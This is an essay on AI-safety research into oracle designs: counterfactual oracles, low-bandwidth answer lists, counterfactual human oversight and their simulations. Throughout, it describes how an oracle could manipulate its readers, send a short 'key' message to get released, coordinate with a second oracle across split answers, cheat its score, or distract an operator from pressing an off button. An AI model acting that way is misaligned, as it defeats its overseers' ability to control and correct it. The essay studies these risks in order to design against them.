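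Armstrong's preferred remedy, making erasures rarer, has a milder form of the same drawback. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of erasure, the owner would rarely have to go a year without a forecast, but the oracle would be scored only once every thousand questions on average.

### If the oracle can foresee the draw

The proof assumes that erasure is possible when the oracle answers. If the oracle knows for certain that its answer will be erased, the best forecast is still the expected unread profit. If it knows for certain that the owner will read the answer, every output earns 0, including gibberish and *e*. The oracle then has no reason to manipulate the owner or to be accurate, like the safe but useless oracle whose episode ends as soon as it answers.

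This indifference is easily broken. Suppose a flaw in training has left the oracle with a slight preference for higher profits, so that it gains a little by raising its forecast by 0.5. The change adds 0.25 to the squared error, so with a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, the expected penalty is 0.0025. The oracle will raise its forecast only if it gains more than that. If it knows that no erasure is coming, the expected penalty is zero, and even the smallest preference will lead it to raise the forecast.

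The proof still holds if the oracle can partly predict whether its answer will be erased. If a clue lowers its estimate of the chance of erasure from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the honest forecast still has the highest expected reward, provided that the clue contains no information about the profit. But the penalty for any deviation becomes 10,000 times smaller, and a system with imprecise estimates might not respond to it.

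Being able to predict the draw causes a different problem for a system that learns from its scores. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, quotes Paul Christiano's account of why the draw should come after the answer. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't tell the cases that train it from the cases that people use, so good behaviour in the first carries over to the second. A system that could predict erasures might forecast accurately in those cases and do anything in the others without lowering its score.

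Making the draw in advance and storing the result on a computer would be risky, because the oracle might find or infer it. The draw also has to be unrelated to the subject of the question. If the operators used power failures to decide when to erase the answer, and each failure cut the company's earnings from 6 to 4, the oracle would forecast 4 every time. That is the correct expectation given an erasure, but it is no use to an owner whose power stayed on.

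### The experiment with 26 companies

The network in Armstrong's experiment was a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units. In each episode, it forecast the profit of a randomly chosen company. The companies' average unread profits ranged from 23 down to −2 in steps of 1, and each profit varied randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

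The network learns only from erased forecasts, so once fully trained it forecasts 6 for a company whose profit averages 6 when nobody reads the forecast. Publishing the forecast raises that average to 7.8, and the fixed point is 10.5. Armstrong graphed the error that remains on published forecasts without giving the figure, but it can be calculated from the setup.

Suppose the network has learned every company's average, *m*, exactly. A company's unread profit is *m* plus a random deviation *d*, so its profit after publication is

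0.7(m + d) + 0.6m = 1.3m + 0.7d.

The forecast is *m*, so its error is 0.3m + 0.7d. Because *d* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the mean squared error for a given company is 0.09m² + 0.49. The average of m² over the 26 companies is 166.5, so the overall mean squared error is about 15.5. For erased forecasts it is 1, the variance of *d*.

The error is largest for the most profitable companies. It is about 48 for the company with an average of 23, and 0.49 for the one with an average of 0. The forecasts still rank the companies correctly, because publishing all of them multiplies every average by 1.3. An owner who only wants to know which company will do best can rely on them, as long as every company reacts to its forecast in the same way.

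A forecaster that trained on published forecasts could do better than either figure. If it forecast each company's fixed point, 1.75m, its mean squared error would fall to 0.49, about half the lowest possible error on erased forecasts. Publication gives the forecast some control over the profit and reduces the random variation. A developer who compared the two systems only on accuracy would therefore choose the one that exploits the feedback loop.

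This partial control also explains why the error started out lower on published forecasts than on erased ones, as Armstrong noted. An untrained network that forecast 0 for every company would have a mean squared error of about 168 on erased forecasts and 82 on published ones.

The experiment confirms that a system trained only on erased forecasts learns to predict what happens when nobody reads them. It is not evidence about manipulation, because such a small network, with no information about its readers, could not have planned to influence them.

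The gap between 6 and 7.8 later led Heitzig (2026) to reject counterfactual questions. He argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people who have read an answer know that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a world where nobody read it instead of the actual one.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range determined entirely by a fixed rule. If the outcome rises smoothly with the forecast, and a few other conditions hold, the range runs from the outcome without a forecast to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly updating the forecast. For the company, the range is 6 to 10.5. If the owner adopts any number in this range as the forecast, the expected profit also falls within the range. For example, a forecast of 6 leads to an expected profit of 7.8, and a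 forecast of 10.5 leads to 10.5.

The range remains correct after the owner reads it, but it is less precise than a single number. If the owner knows how strongly people react to forecasts, they can also correct the counterfactual answer from 6 to 7.8. Otherwise, they cannot tell how far from 6 the profit will be.

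## The low-bandwidth oracle, and a simulation that compares the designs

Armstrong's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, makes predictions about the world its readers live in, whereas a counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. Someone reads the low-bandwidth oracle's answer and acts on it, and the oracle later receives a reward that depends on what happened, so it could gain by influencing that person. As a safeguard, it has to pick one item from a short list, L, that its users have drawn up.

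*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had already suggested restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that it would need much longer to persuade anyone. Letting it give a probability to three significant figures would increase the risk, although people would need fewer follow-up questions. The difference can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A choice among 1,000 options carries about 10 bits, roughly as much as two letters of the alphabet. An oracle with three possible answers would have to answer seven times to convey that much.

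### How short the list has to be

In the 2017 paper, the key is the shortest message that would persuade the questioner to release the oracle. If the key is K bits long, the list must have far fewer than 2ᴷ items. For a 20-bit key, 2ᴷ is about a million, so a list of 30 is short enough. But nobody knows K, so the questioner has to guess it and keep the list far shorter than the resulting 2ᴷ.

Limiting an oracle to a few bits doesn't limit the effect its answer can have. The 2013 chapter conceded that an oracle with very few possible answers could still use them to push human development in a particular direction. If a list of possible profits includes zero, the oracle could cause a healthy company to close by forecasting zero. But the owner can go through a list of 30 items in advance, ask what would happen if the oracle chose each one, and strike out the dangerous ones. Nobody could do that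 for every possible text, and being able to check every answer may be a bigger advantage of the list than the limit on information.

The limit applies to a single answer, so the reward has to be confined to a single answer too. An oracle that cared about later rewards could send a 10-bit message in two answers from a list of 32, or in ten yes-or-no answers. An oracle that cares only about the current reward gains nothing by sending half a message. For a question about next year's share prices, the episode lasts a year, and people read the answer before the reward is decided, so the short list is the only protection.

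Even a little weight on later episodes could matter. If two items on the list have expected rewards of 0.90 and 0.89, the oracle can send one bit of a longer message by choosing between them, losing at most 0.01 in expected reward. For oracles with this flaw, Armstrong recommended even shorter lists, and questions with one clearly best answer that people can check later.

### Asking a question by setting a reward

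The list tells the oracle what it can say, and the reward tells it what the questioner wants to know. For a list of shares, Armstrong suggested a reward based on the rank *r* that the chosen share achieves by the end of the year:

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of shares on the list. The top share earns 1 and the bottom share earns 0. A questioner who cares mainly about finding the winner could use R = 1/r instead.

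The two rewards can lead to different answers. Suppose that, of ten shares, one is certain to come second, and another has a 60% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of coming last. Under the first reward, choosing the safe share earns 8/9, or about 0.89, and choosing the risky one earns 0.6 on average. Under the second, the safe choice earns 0.5 and the risky one earns 0.64 on average.

The questioner doesn't have to explain the reward, because a capable oracle could work out what the person will probably reward. Armstrong therefore thought people could use this design for goals they can't define but would recognise when they saw them. The counterfactual oracle can't easily handle such goals, because a machine has to score its answers. But an oracle whose reward depends on a person's opinion gains from anything that improves that opinion. Armstrong himself raised this objection in 2013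 to training oracles on human approval.

### Questions that keep the same best answer

Since people read the answer, it can change the outcome. Armstrong defined a class of questions for which this does no harm and called them top answer preserving. Let φ stand for the case in which the oracle gives no answer, and R(o) for the reward attached to item *o*. A question is top answer preserving if the same item comes first in both of these rankings:

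- the items ranked by 𝔼(R(o) | φ), their expected reward if nobody hears an answer
- the items ranked by 𝔼(R(o) | o), their expected reward if the oracle gives that item as its answer

The question "Which of the five sealed bids we received yesterday is the lowest?" passes because no answer can change the bids. Armstrong's general example was a past event whose result is settled but not yet known.

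The low-bandwidth oracle can fail on a question like "Which of these three shares will rise most this year?" Suppose that without an answer the shares would rise by 5%, 4% and 2%. The first two belong to large companies, and a recommendation from the oracle would add one percentage point to either. The third belongs to a tiny company, and a recommendation would add ten. The oracle gets the most reward by naming the third share, which then rises by 12%, the most of the three. Armstrong considered such questions the worst for this design, because the oracle makes an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

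A question can pass even if the answer affects the outcome. If a recommendation added three points to any of the shares, the first would still be the best choice. The questioner only needs to know that people's reaction won't change which item comes first, although that may be hard to establish without knowing how they will react.

Armstrong tested the design on the fictional companies he had used for the counterfactual oracle. He numbered them from 0 to 25 in order of decreasing profit and showed a network 14 of them at a time. When nobody reacted to its choice, the right answer was the lowest number shown. In a second version, the reaction favoured even-numbered companies so strongly that the right answer was nearly always the lowest even number. The network did better in the first version, which Armstrong attributed to the simpler rule. If the 14 companies are chosen at random, the reaction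 changes the right answer in about 32% of cases. In those cases the question is not top answer preserving, and the reward favours the company that gains from being named.

### Funding the chosen project beside a random one

Suppose someone wants an oracle to pick the project most likely to succeed from a list of a thousand research projects. Armstrong proposed funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random from the list, so that there is something to compare the result with. The oracle gets its reward if its choice does better. People can judge "better" however they like, so the method works for research whose value nobody can put into a formula. In *Contest*, the 2019 post in which he offered $1,000 for good questions, he applied the method to AI safety teams, with a year of funding before the comparison.

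The random project acts as a control. If funding and attention improve every project by about the same amount, they don't help the oracle's choice to win. But the judges may expect more from a project that a brilliant machine recommended, and so favour it whatever its results. The questioner could prevent this by not telling the judges which project the oracle chose.

The reward also affects what kind of project the oracle looks for. Suppose a typical project's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A project that always produces 7 beats a random rival 70% of the time. A long shot with a 20% chance of producing 1,000, and otherwise nothing, wins only 20% of the time, although its average value is 200. An oracle rewarded for winning picks the project that always produces 7. To find the long shot, the questioner would have to base the reward on the margin by which the chosen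 project beats its rival.

### Two oracles and a 10-bit answer

Choosing one project from a list of a thousand takes about 10 bits, which may be more than the questioner considers safe. The questioner could get round this limit by dividing the question. The 2018 version of the paper describes a case in which two oracles each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer. For instance, the first oracle could choose one of 32 research fields, and the second could choose one of 32 projects in that field.

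Neither oracle can send more than 5 bits, but together they can select any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages. If a 10-bit message would persuade the questioner to release them, they can coordinate to send it without a secret channel. The second oracle can recognise that the first answer is half of the message, and that supplying the other half would earn it the maximum reward. The first oracle can predict this, so it has a reason to send the first half.

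This works because neither oracle receives its reward until the questioner has both answers. The remedy is to check the first answer and reward the first oracle before the second one speaks. Armstrong illustrated this with a hundred doors, 99 of them trapped. One oracle gives the first digit of the safe door's number and another gives the second, so nobody can check either digit alone. If there are instead ten doors with ten more behind each, a sign painted behind the right first door can confirm the first answer, and the first oracle's episode can end before the second oracle's begins.

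Many questions don't divide into parts that can be scored separately. For example, the choice of a research field has no result until somebody funds a project in it, so the questioner can't settle the first oracle's reward before asking the second.

### A simulation of four oracles

In June 2019 Armstrong used a small simulation to compare both of his designs with two less cautious ones. Paul Christiano had asked him whether the counterfactual design needed a reward, and Armstrong had concluded a month earlier that a simple sequence predictor could replace the agent. The oracles in the simulation therefore only predict the next number in a series.

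On each turn, an oracle outputs a prediction *x* between −5 and 5. The computer then draws a random outcome *y*, and the oracle's loss is the squared error, (x − y)². The prediction determines both the average outcome, f(x), and its standard deviation, g(x):

- f(x) is 2x + 2 up to x = −1, then x + 1 up to x = 1, and −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 above that.
- g(x) is 0 up to x = −2.5, then 1 up to x = 1, and equal to x above that.

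The average outcome equals the prediction at two ordinary fixed points, −2 and 4. Armstrong made an exception in a tiny region around 2.5, where the prediction is perfectly accurate. This represents wireheading, which here means getting a perfect score by hacking the setup or tricking a human.

The expected loss is (x − f(x))² + g(x)², the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome plus the variance of the outcome. For the predictions that matter most, it works out as follows:

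| Prediction | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 (cheating) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

**The deluded oracle** ignores its own effect on the outcome. Its first prediction is random, and each later prediction is the average of all the outcomes it has seen. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. It ended at 4 in 69.3% of the runs and got stuck at −5 in the rest.

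These proportions make sense because the oracle drifts away from −2, and 70 per cent of the possible starting predictions lie above that point. A prediction slightly above or below −2 leads to an average outcome further from −2 in the same direction. An oracle that drifts downwards stops at −5, the lowest prediction it can make, although the outcome there is −8.

This oracle gets worse with training. It ends with a loss of 16 or 9, while predictions between −1 and 1 have an expected loss of 2. Researchers who study performative prediction, in which a forecast affects what it forecasts, have proved that this can happen in general. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a model can be stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it has influenced leaves it unchanged, without having the lowest possible loss.

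Armstrong added that if the curve were steeper at 4, this oracle would behave chaotically and never settle there. That could happen to an oracle that copied only the latest outcome, but one that averages all past outcomes changes its prediction less and less, so it can still settle at 4 when the curve slopes steeply downwards.

**The low-bandwidth oracle** can choose only among the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It tries them in rotation for the first 1,000 turns, and for the remaining 9,000 it repeats the one that had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of the runs and −3 in 49.7%.

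Both choices have an expected loss of 1. A prediction of −2 is right on average, but the outcome varies. A prediction of −3 always leads to an outcome of −4, so it is always wrong by 1. The oracle tries each number about 91 times and chooses −2 if the squared errors for that prediction happen to average less than 1. In about half the runs, it settled on −3, which is never correct.

**The high-bandwidth oracle** works the same way but has 101 options, from −5.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. One of them is 2.5, and when the oracle tries it, it gets a loss of zero and repeats it for the rest of the run.

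The low-bandwidth oracle missed the cheating point, 2.5, only because its list contained only whole numbers. Armstrong chose both the point and the list. With a list of half-integers, the oracle would have had 21 options and found the same cheat. If he had drawn 11 options at random from the 101, the chance of including 2.5 would have been about 11%. The simulation shows that a simple search with no understanding of people will use a cheating answer if it can try one. It doesn't estimate how common such answers are among real messages, or how short a real list would have to be to exclude them.

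The search also differs from the danger the paper describes. This oracle discovered the cheat by publishing it and seeing the score. If the cheat were a message that frees the oracle, the oracle would escape on the first trial. A superintelligent oracle might predict the effect without a trial, but nothing in the simulation can do this.

Without the cheating point, the 101-option oracle would usually have chosen −2.5, which has the lowest loss of the remaining options. The outcome after that forecast is always −3, so the oracle would knowingly give a wrong forecast because doing so makes the outcome perfectly predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule always prevents this. For each one, people can react in ways that make the best-scoring prediction differ from the fixed point, even when there is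 only one fixed point.

Requiring the oracle to report a fixed point would still let it choose between −2 and 4. The expected squared error is lower at −2, because the outcome varies less there. Heitzig warns against leaving an oracle any such choice, since it could come to prefer worlds that are easier to predict. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If investors read the answer, either 10% or 90% might prove accurate, and nothing in the question determines which the oracle should report.

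**The counterfactual oracle** has a 1 in 10 chance of erasure on each turn. After an erasure, the computer replaces the prediction with 0 and draws the outcome using that 0, so the average outcome is 1. The oracle uses the same averaging method as the deluded oracle, but it learns only from the erased turns. Its predictions quickly converge to 1.

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to move to the cheating point. If it predicted 2.5 on an erased turn, the computer would still send out 0, and the expected loss would be (2.5 − 1)² + 1 = 3.25. The cheat works only when the world receives 2.5, and the oracle doesn't learn from those turns.

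Armstrong gave this oracle's loss as (x − 1)², which falls to zero as the prediction approaches 1. That leaves out the variance of the outcome, which is also 1, so the full expected loss is (x − 1)² + 1 and can't fall below 1. The omission doesn't change which prediction is best, but it does affect the comparison with the other three oracles, whose losses include the variance. With the variance included, the counterfactual oracle does exactly as well as the low-bandwidth one, and worse than an oracle that always predicts −2.5.

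That loss applies only to erased predictions. When people read the prediction of 1, the average outcome and the expected loss are both 2.

The answer also depends on what the world receives in place of an erased prediction. Armstrong used 0. If he had used −3, every erased turn would have produced an outcome of −4, and the same oracle would have learned to predict −4.

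## Erasure as a way of choosing training data

The counterfactual oracle in Armstrong's simulation escaped the feedback loop because it learned only from erased turns. Erasure can therefore be seen as a rule for choosing which cases a system learns from. Paul Christiano had reached a similar rule by 2015, while working on how a person could supervise a machine that makes decisions faster than anyone can check them.

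### A human in the counterfactual loop

An autonomous machine may act alone, follow a human's instructions, or act while a human watches and can override it. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on his AI control blog, Christiano added another arrangement, which he also called counterfactual oversight:

1. Each time the system needs feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin. Christiano's example is a 0.001% chance of heads, or 1 in 100,000.
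2. After heads, a human receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the system has made the decision.
3. After tails, nobody consults the human.
4. In both cases, the system predicts what the human would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

If the machines in a warehouse make a million decisions a day, the overseer has to review about ten of them and can spend most of an hour on each. Christiano thought a large group, even a whole democracy, could also serve as the overseer, because the feedback doesn't have to arrive before the machine acts.

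He kept people involved because simple goals misfire. A trading system told to buy any asset whose price it expects to rise might buy one that is unethical to own or that the authorities are about to freeze. Nobody can list all such objections in advance, but a system that predicts the overseer's reaction can anticipate many of them.

The real consultations give the system something definite to predict and supply training data. A capable system might need few of them, just as someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan to drop them.

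This idea grew into a research project called Counterfactual Human Oversight, which Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*. Christiano, then a PhD student at Berkeley, received $50,000 for it from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Tegmark (2015) announced the winners in *And the winners are…* on 1 July 2015, after reviewers had considered almost 300 proposals. Christiano must have applied well before then, so he probably had the idea before Armstrong published his oracle trick on 3 June.

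The two designs use chance in opposite ways. Armstrong's random event removes people from the process, and Christiano's brings a person in.

| Part of the design | Counterfactual oracle | Counterfactual oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Rare random event | Nobody reads the answer | A human gives feedback |
| What the system predicts | What will happen if nobody reads the answer | What the human will say if consulted |
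| What happens the rest of the time | People read the answer and decide what to do | The system acts on its prediction |
| Source of the correct answer | A record that an automated judge can read | The human's considered opinion |
| Main purpose | To remove the incentive to influence readers | To let one person supervise many fast decisions |

Armstrong's oracle also differs from Christiano's system in having no influence on the outcome in the cases where it is scored, because nobody sees its answer. Christiano's system acts on its prediction even when the coin comes up heads, so its action can affect the feedback. For example, a trading system might predict that the overseer will approve of a large purchase. It buys, the purchase pushes the price up, and a week later the overseer sees the profit and approves. To rule this out, the overseer would have to give an opinion without learning what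 the system did or what came of it.

Christiano wrote that any form of oversight, including the counterfactual loop, requires a system with no motive to cut the human out. He thought that with a good predictor, every failure would be either a mistaken prediction or a mistake that would also have happened under real human oversight.

That second kind of mistake matters more as machines improve. Christiano told Kumar that a weak chess player might criticise a strong computer's move and realise only later that the computer was right. He proposed having other AI systems help the evaluator. Armstrong's automated judge avoids this difficulty by waiting for the outcome, but it can score only questions whose outcome a machine can read.

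### Choosing the labels after the answer

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argued that his scheme was close to what engineers already do. In supervised learning, engineers usually collect examples labelled with the correct answers, train a system on them and then put it to use. The examples may later go out of date as the world changes, or the system may have learned a coincidence in them that doesn't hold elsewhere.

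The usual remedy is to keep collecting examples that resemble the cases the system handles in use, ideally a random sample of those cases. Christiano's scheme gets such a sample by waiting until the system has responded to a case, then deciding whether to label it with a random draw that the system can't predict.

He thought this precaution would usually be excessive and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for it, but he valued it as a check on the extreme case. Before working it out, he had expected that training by humans could never define correct behaviour for a sophisticated AI.

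For an oracle, the guarantee covers what the system outputs but not whether the output turns out accurate. A profit forecast that is right on average when it is erased will still be wrong if the owner reads it and reacts.

Random sampling also catches rare failures late. If a certain kind of question makes an oracle produce a dangerous answer, and operators erase one answer in a hundred, people will read an average of 99 such answers before one becomes a training case. At Christiano's rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly 100,000 bad decisions would take effect first. Systems that share their training data can correct a common fault quickly, but this kind of sampling does not prevent a disaster that a single bad decision can cause.

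By 2016 Christiano was describing a different way of choosing cases. He told Kumar that people should review the decisions where feedback would most reduce the system's uncertainty. For example, a phone might interrupt a call with a calendar reminder for the first time, and send a record of that decision to an evaluator because its confidence was low. This uses the evaluator's time better than choosing cases by coin flip, but it gives up the guarantee, because a wrong decision made with high confidence would not be sent for review.

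### Whether the oracle needs erasure at all

In 2018 Christiano asked Armstrong whether the counterfactual design was necessary and suggested an ordinary learning system, which looks for the function that best fits past data and applies it to the next case. Armstrong examined this alternative in October of that year and called it a backward-facing oracle. His own oracle was forward-looking, because it chose each answer to maximize the expected score on that answer.

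The difference matters when people read the predictions. A forward-looking oracle without erasure searches for the prediction that will score best once people have reacted to it, while a backward-facing one only fits its records. The deluded oracle in Armstrong's later simulation is a very simple backward-facing oracle that predicts the average of past outcomes.

Suppose the outcome is the square of the published prediction. Predictions of 0 and 1 are both fixed points. A backward-facing oracle that starts at 0.9 gets an outcome of 0.81, and its predictions drift down towards 0. They would drift the same way even if outcomes varied more near 0, making the error smaller at 1. Armstrong concluded that such an oracle doesn't really minimise its error.

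He saw this as an advantage. A very long number could encode a computer program and a convincing message urging people to run it, and the program could make the outcome equal to that number. Publishing the number would then make it a perfect prediction. But a slightly different number would encode nothing, so a system that approaches its answers gradually would have no way to reach the one that works. Armstrong judged that the backward-facing oracle was very unlikely to find such a message and avoided many of the problems he had designed erasure to solve.

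His main criticism concerned false beliefs. In another of his examples, a prediction *z* leads to the outcome −z³ + 1.5z. Predictions settle near either 0.71 or −0.71, depending on where they start. If the first few outcomes happen to be high in even-numbered hours and low in odd ones, the oracle may infer that the outcome depends on the hour. It then correctly predicts 0.71 in every even hour and −0.71 in every odd hour. Its own predictions cause the pattern, but it has no way to represent this.

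A commenter later disputed the reassuring part of the argument. A more capable system could infer from other data that a manipulative number exists, without having to find it by small steps. If it didn't find the number, that would be a failure to generalise, which AI researchers try to eliminate. Armstrong agreed that he had changed his mind. He now thought that there were smoother routes to manipulation than the one he had considered, and that every self-confirming oracle had problems, including some that aren't clearly "manipulation". He added a note saying that four later posts superseded his post.

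Christiano was not persuaded that erasure was needed. In 2019 he pointed out that when engineers fit a model to recorded data, they compare many candidate versions on the same records. A candidate can't improve its score by influencing people, because the recorded outcomes occurred while people were seeing other versions' predictions. He accepted that repeated retraining would move the predictions to a fixed point, and asked why that was bad. He wanted to avoid powerful systems that work against people, and he didn't think this process would create one.

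His argument gives a good reason to think that fitting old records doesn't directly reward manipulation. But the owner who closes a healthy company after reading a forecast of zero loses it even if nothing was trying to make that happen. Erasure also addresses this harm, because it keeps the reaction to the forecast out of the training data.

### Predicting the next observation

In May 2019, Armstrong answered the other half of Christiano's question and showed that the counterfactual design didn't need a reward function. In this version, the oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. When the system randomly erases a prediction, it adds a special mark to the record of observations. The oracle makes every new prediction as if the mark had just appeared, whether or not that prediction will be erased.

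Let *h* be the record so far, *y* the next observation and E the erasure mark. For any two predictions *p* and *p′*, the design requires that

P(y | h, E, p) = P(y | h, E, p′).

After an erasure, the probability of each possible observation must not depend on the oracle's prediction. This condition is stronger than the paper's, which concerned only the expected outcome.

The company's record contains ordinary years, in which the owner read a forecast and the profit rose in response, and a few marked years, in which the owner read nothing. The oracle always forecasts as if the coming year were marked. Unlike a system that learns only from erased forecasts, it can also learn about general business conditions from the ordinary years, as long as it accounts for how marked years differ.

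The mark protects the owner only if the oracle learns what it means, which is a serious condition when marks are rare. Suppose one year in a hundred is marked, and the oracle ignores the mark and averages all the years together. Under the 70% and 60% rule, its forecasts for a company with an unread profit of 6 would settle at about 10.4, almost the same as the fixed point of 10.5.

Armstrong noted that operators can also use the mark to estimate how much a published forecast influences events, by comparing the oracle's predictions for a marked year and an ordinary one. If the owner is about to read a forecast of 6, the oracle predicts 6 for a marked year and 7.8 for an ordinary one, so publication adds 1.8. The operators would have to keep the comparison from the owner, who would otherwise react to it as well.

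He also extended the method to an AI that takes actions, where the designers want to stop it from using certain routes to its goal. They choose a harmless default action and calculate how likely each state of the forbidden route would be under that default. The AI then has to evaluate all its actions with those same probabilities. If *b* is the state of the forbidden route, *a* an action and S the score, the AI maximises

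Σ P(b | default) · 𝔼(S | b, a),

where the sum covers every possible state *b*.

Suppose an AI has an off button, which someone has a 50% chance of pressing if the AI takes the default action. If the AI works normally, it scores 8 when nobody presses the button and 2 when somebody does. If it spends some effort on distracting the operator, those scores become 7 and 2, but the chance of a press falls to 10%. For an ordinary maximiser, the expected score is 5 for working normally and 6.5 for distracting the operator, so it chooses the distraction. Armstrong's rule keeps the chance at 50% in both calculations, which lowers the distraction's score to 4.5, so the AI works normally. For the oracle, the rule excludes the influence a prediction has through people reading it.

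The rule requires that any state possible under the default also be possible under every other action. Otherwise, the AI can't calculate the score it would get in that state. For example, it could not evaluate an action that made pressing the button impossible.

### Wei Dai's translation

By September 2019, the literature contained several names for closely related ideas. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these discussions, connected them in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In his account, when Armstrong writes that an answer is erased, he means only that chance has selected that episode for training. The design then consists of four ordinary parts:

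- **Supervised training.** A simple program measures the distance between the oracle's answer and the correct one. Nobody else sees the answer during a training episode.
- **Independent labels.** The correct answer comes from a process that the oracle's answer can't affect. People may read the question while they produce the label, but they may not read the oracle's answer.
- **Online learning.** The oracle continues to learn while people use it, so it can adapt when the world changes. It may perform badly while it is adapting.
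- **Random selection.** Chance picks the training episodes after the oracle has answered, as in Christiano's scheme.

The first part changes how much the oracle learns from each erasure. Suppose it forecasts a profit of 9 and the actual profit is 6. A reward based on squared error is −9, the same as if the profit had been 12, so the reward alone doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low. A label gives the oracle the actual profit, so it can correct the forecast in the right direction.

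Wei Dai also thought supervised training was safer, because a program that only measures a distance gives the oracle little to exploit. He first wrote that this made cheating the score impossible. He withdrew that claim after the researcher Alex Turner pointed out that the program still runs on a physical computer, which a sufficiently capable system might tamper with.

He regarded Christiano's counterfactual oversight as the same method applied to imitating a human. The two match exactly only if the system's prediction does not influence the human's feedback. The second part of his translation requires this, but Christiano's original description did not.

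### Zero reward or no update

Armstrong's reward rule gives the oracle 0 whenever someone reads its answer. In 2019, a critic objected that a learning system's history would then consist almost entirely of zeros, which could teach it the wrong lesson. Wei Dai asked why the system couldn't skip the update in episodes where someone reads the answer. According to the critic, Armstrong thought that a zero would either have the same effect as skipping the update or only slow the learning down.

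The zeros make no difference to a perfect maximiser, because it gets the same 0 for any answer that someone reads. For a learner, the effect depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms change the system in proportion to the reward, so a reward of 0 changes nothing and Armstrong is right. Many others compare each reward with past rewards or with an average, so a zero carries information.

Suppose an oracle scored on negative squared error keeps an average reward for each forecast it has tried. It tries a forecast of 100 for the company that would earn 6. With a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, there is a 60% chance that the judge will score none of the first 50 attempts. The forecast of 100 would then have an average reward of 0, the best possible. A forecast of 6 that the judge has scored even once will almost certainly have a lower average, because profits vary. An oracle that repeats the forecast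 with the best average would keep forecasting 100 until an erasure led the judge to score it.

If accurate forecasts receive positive scores, the error is reversed, and an honest forecast that the judge has never scored looks worthless.

Skipping the update avoids both problems. Armstrong had in effect done this in his experiment with 26 companies, where the network learned only from erased forecasts. Wei Dai's version needs no rule for this, because an episode without a label isn't a training example.

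### The cost in data

Training only on episodes with erasure leaves the oracle with few examples. If operators want 1,000 training cases, the average number of questions they need is 1,000 divided by the chance of erasure. The actual number will typically differ from this average by about 3%.

| Chance of erasure | Questions needed for 1,000 training cases | Time at 1,000 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
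| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 274 years |

In every row, people go without 1,000 answers. Christiano's rate of 1 in 100,000 is reasonable for his warehouse, where a million daily decisions would produce 1,000 consultations in 100 days, but impractical for an oracle that answers a thousand questions a day. A forecast of next year's profit adds a delay, because its label arrives a year after the answer.

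A slow start is also a safety problem. The critic pointed out that an untrained oracle gives more or less random answers, and people read nearly all of them. If erasure is as unlikely as an accidental dangerous message, people might read such a message before the oracle has learned much. Operators could avoid this by erasing every answer at first. After 1,000 questions, they would have their 1,000 training cases and could reduce the chance of erasure to 1 in 1,000, using the occasional new case to keep the oracle up to date. They could also train it on records from before it existed, since nobody had read its forecasts then either.

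The critic replied that this amounts to training a model and then deploying it, which everyone already does. The critic is partly right. If the question is, for example, which of yesterday's sealed bids is lowest, no answer can affect the label, so operators can publish every answer and still train on every case. Random erasure would only reduce the amount of training data.

The company's profit is different, because publishing a forecast changes the profit, which is the training label. If an ordinary system makes 100,000 forecasts and publishes them all, every training example includes the owner's reaction. If each forecast instead has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, the operators get about 1,000 examples without that reaction. They get these only by withholding answers that people wanted, much as a medical trial withholds a treatment from its control group. Ordinary supervised learning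 has no such step, and neither random sampling nor continuous training can replace it.

Withholding answers gives the oracle the right examples to train on, but Wei Dai acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee the trained system will optimize only for the current episode.

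## The 2019 contest and the questions it produced

A counterfactual oracle describes a world where nobody reads its answer, and in that world the event people are asking about may never happen. Suppose a funder wants to know which of a million AI safety projects would achieve the most with a year's money. If nobody reads the answer, the funder may pick a favourite or fund nothing, and almost none of the projects will produce a result to compare with a forecast. To get a useful answer, the funder has to commit in advance to doing something informative if the answer is erased.

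Armstrong used this example in *Contest*, where he offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful. Safety alone would not have been enough. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, the Future of Humanity Institute asked LessWrong readers for suggestions, and one replied that an AI that doesn't destroy the world doesn't automatically save it, because somebody else can still build a dangerous one.

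### Committing to a lottery

In Armstrong's example, the funder promises to pick two teams at random if the oracle's answer is erased, fund both for a year and judge which did better. The funder then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. Every team now has some chance of being funded if the answer is erased, so the question has an answer for each of them.

Armstrong didn't spell out the scoring. The simplest reward is 1 if the lottery makes the oracle's choice team A and that team beats team B, and 0 otherwise. After an erasure, the expected reward for naming a team is then

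(1/1,000,000) × P(the team beats a random rival),

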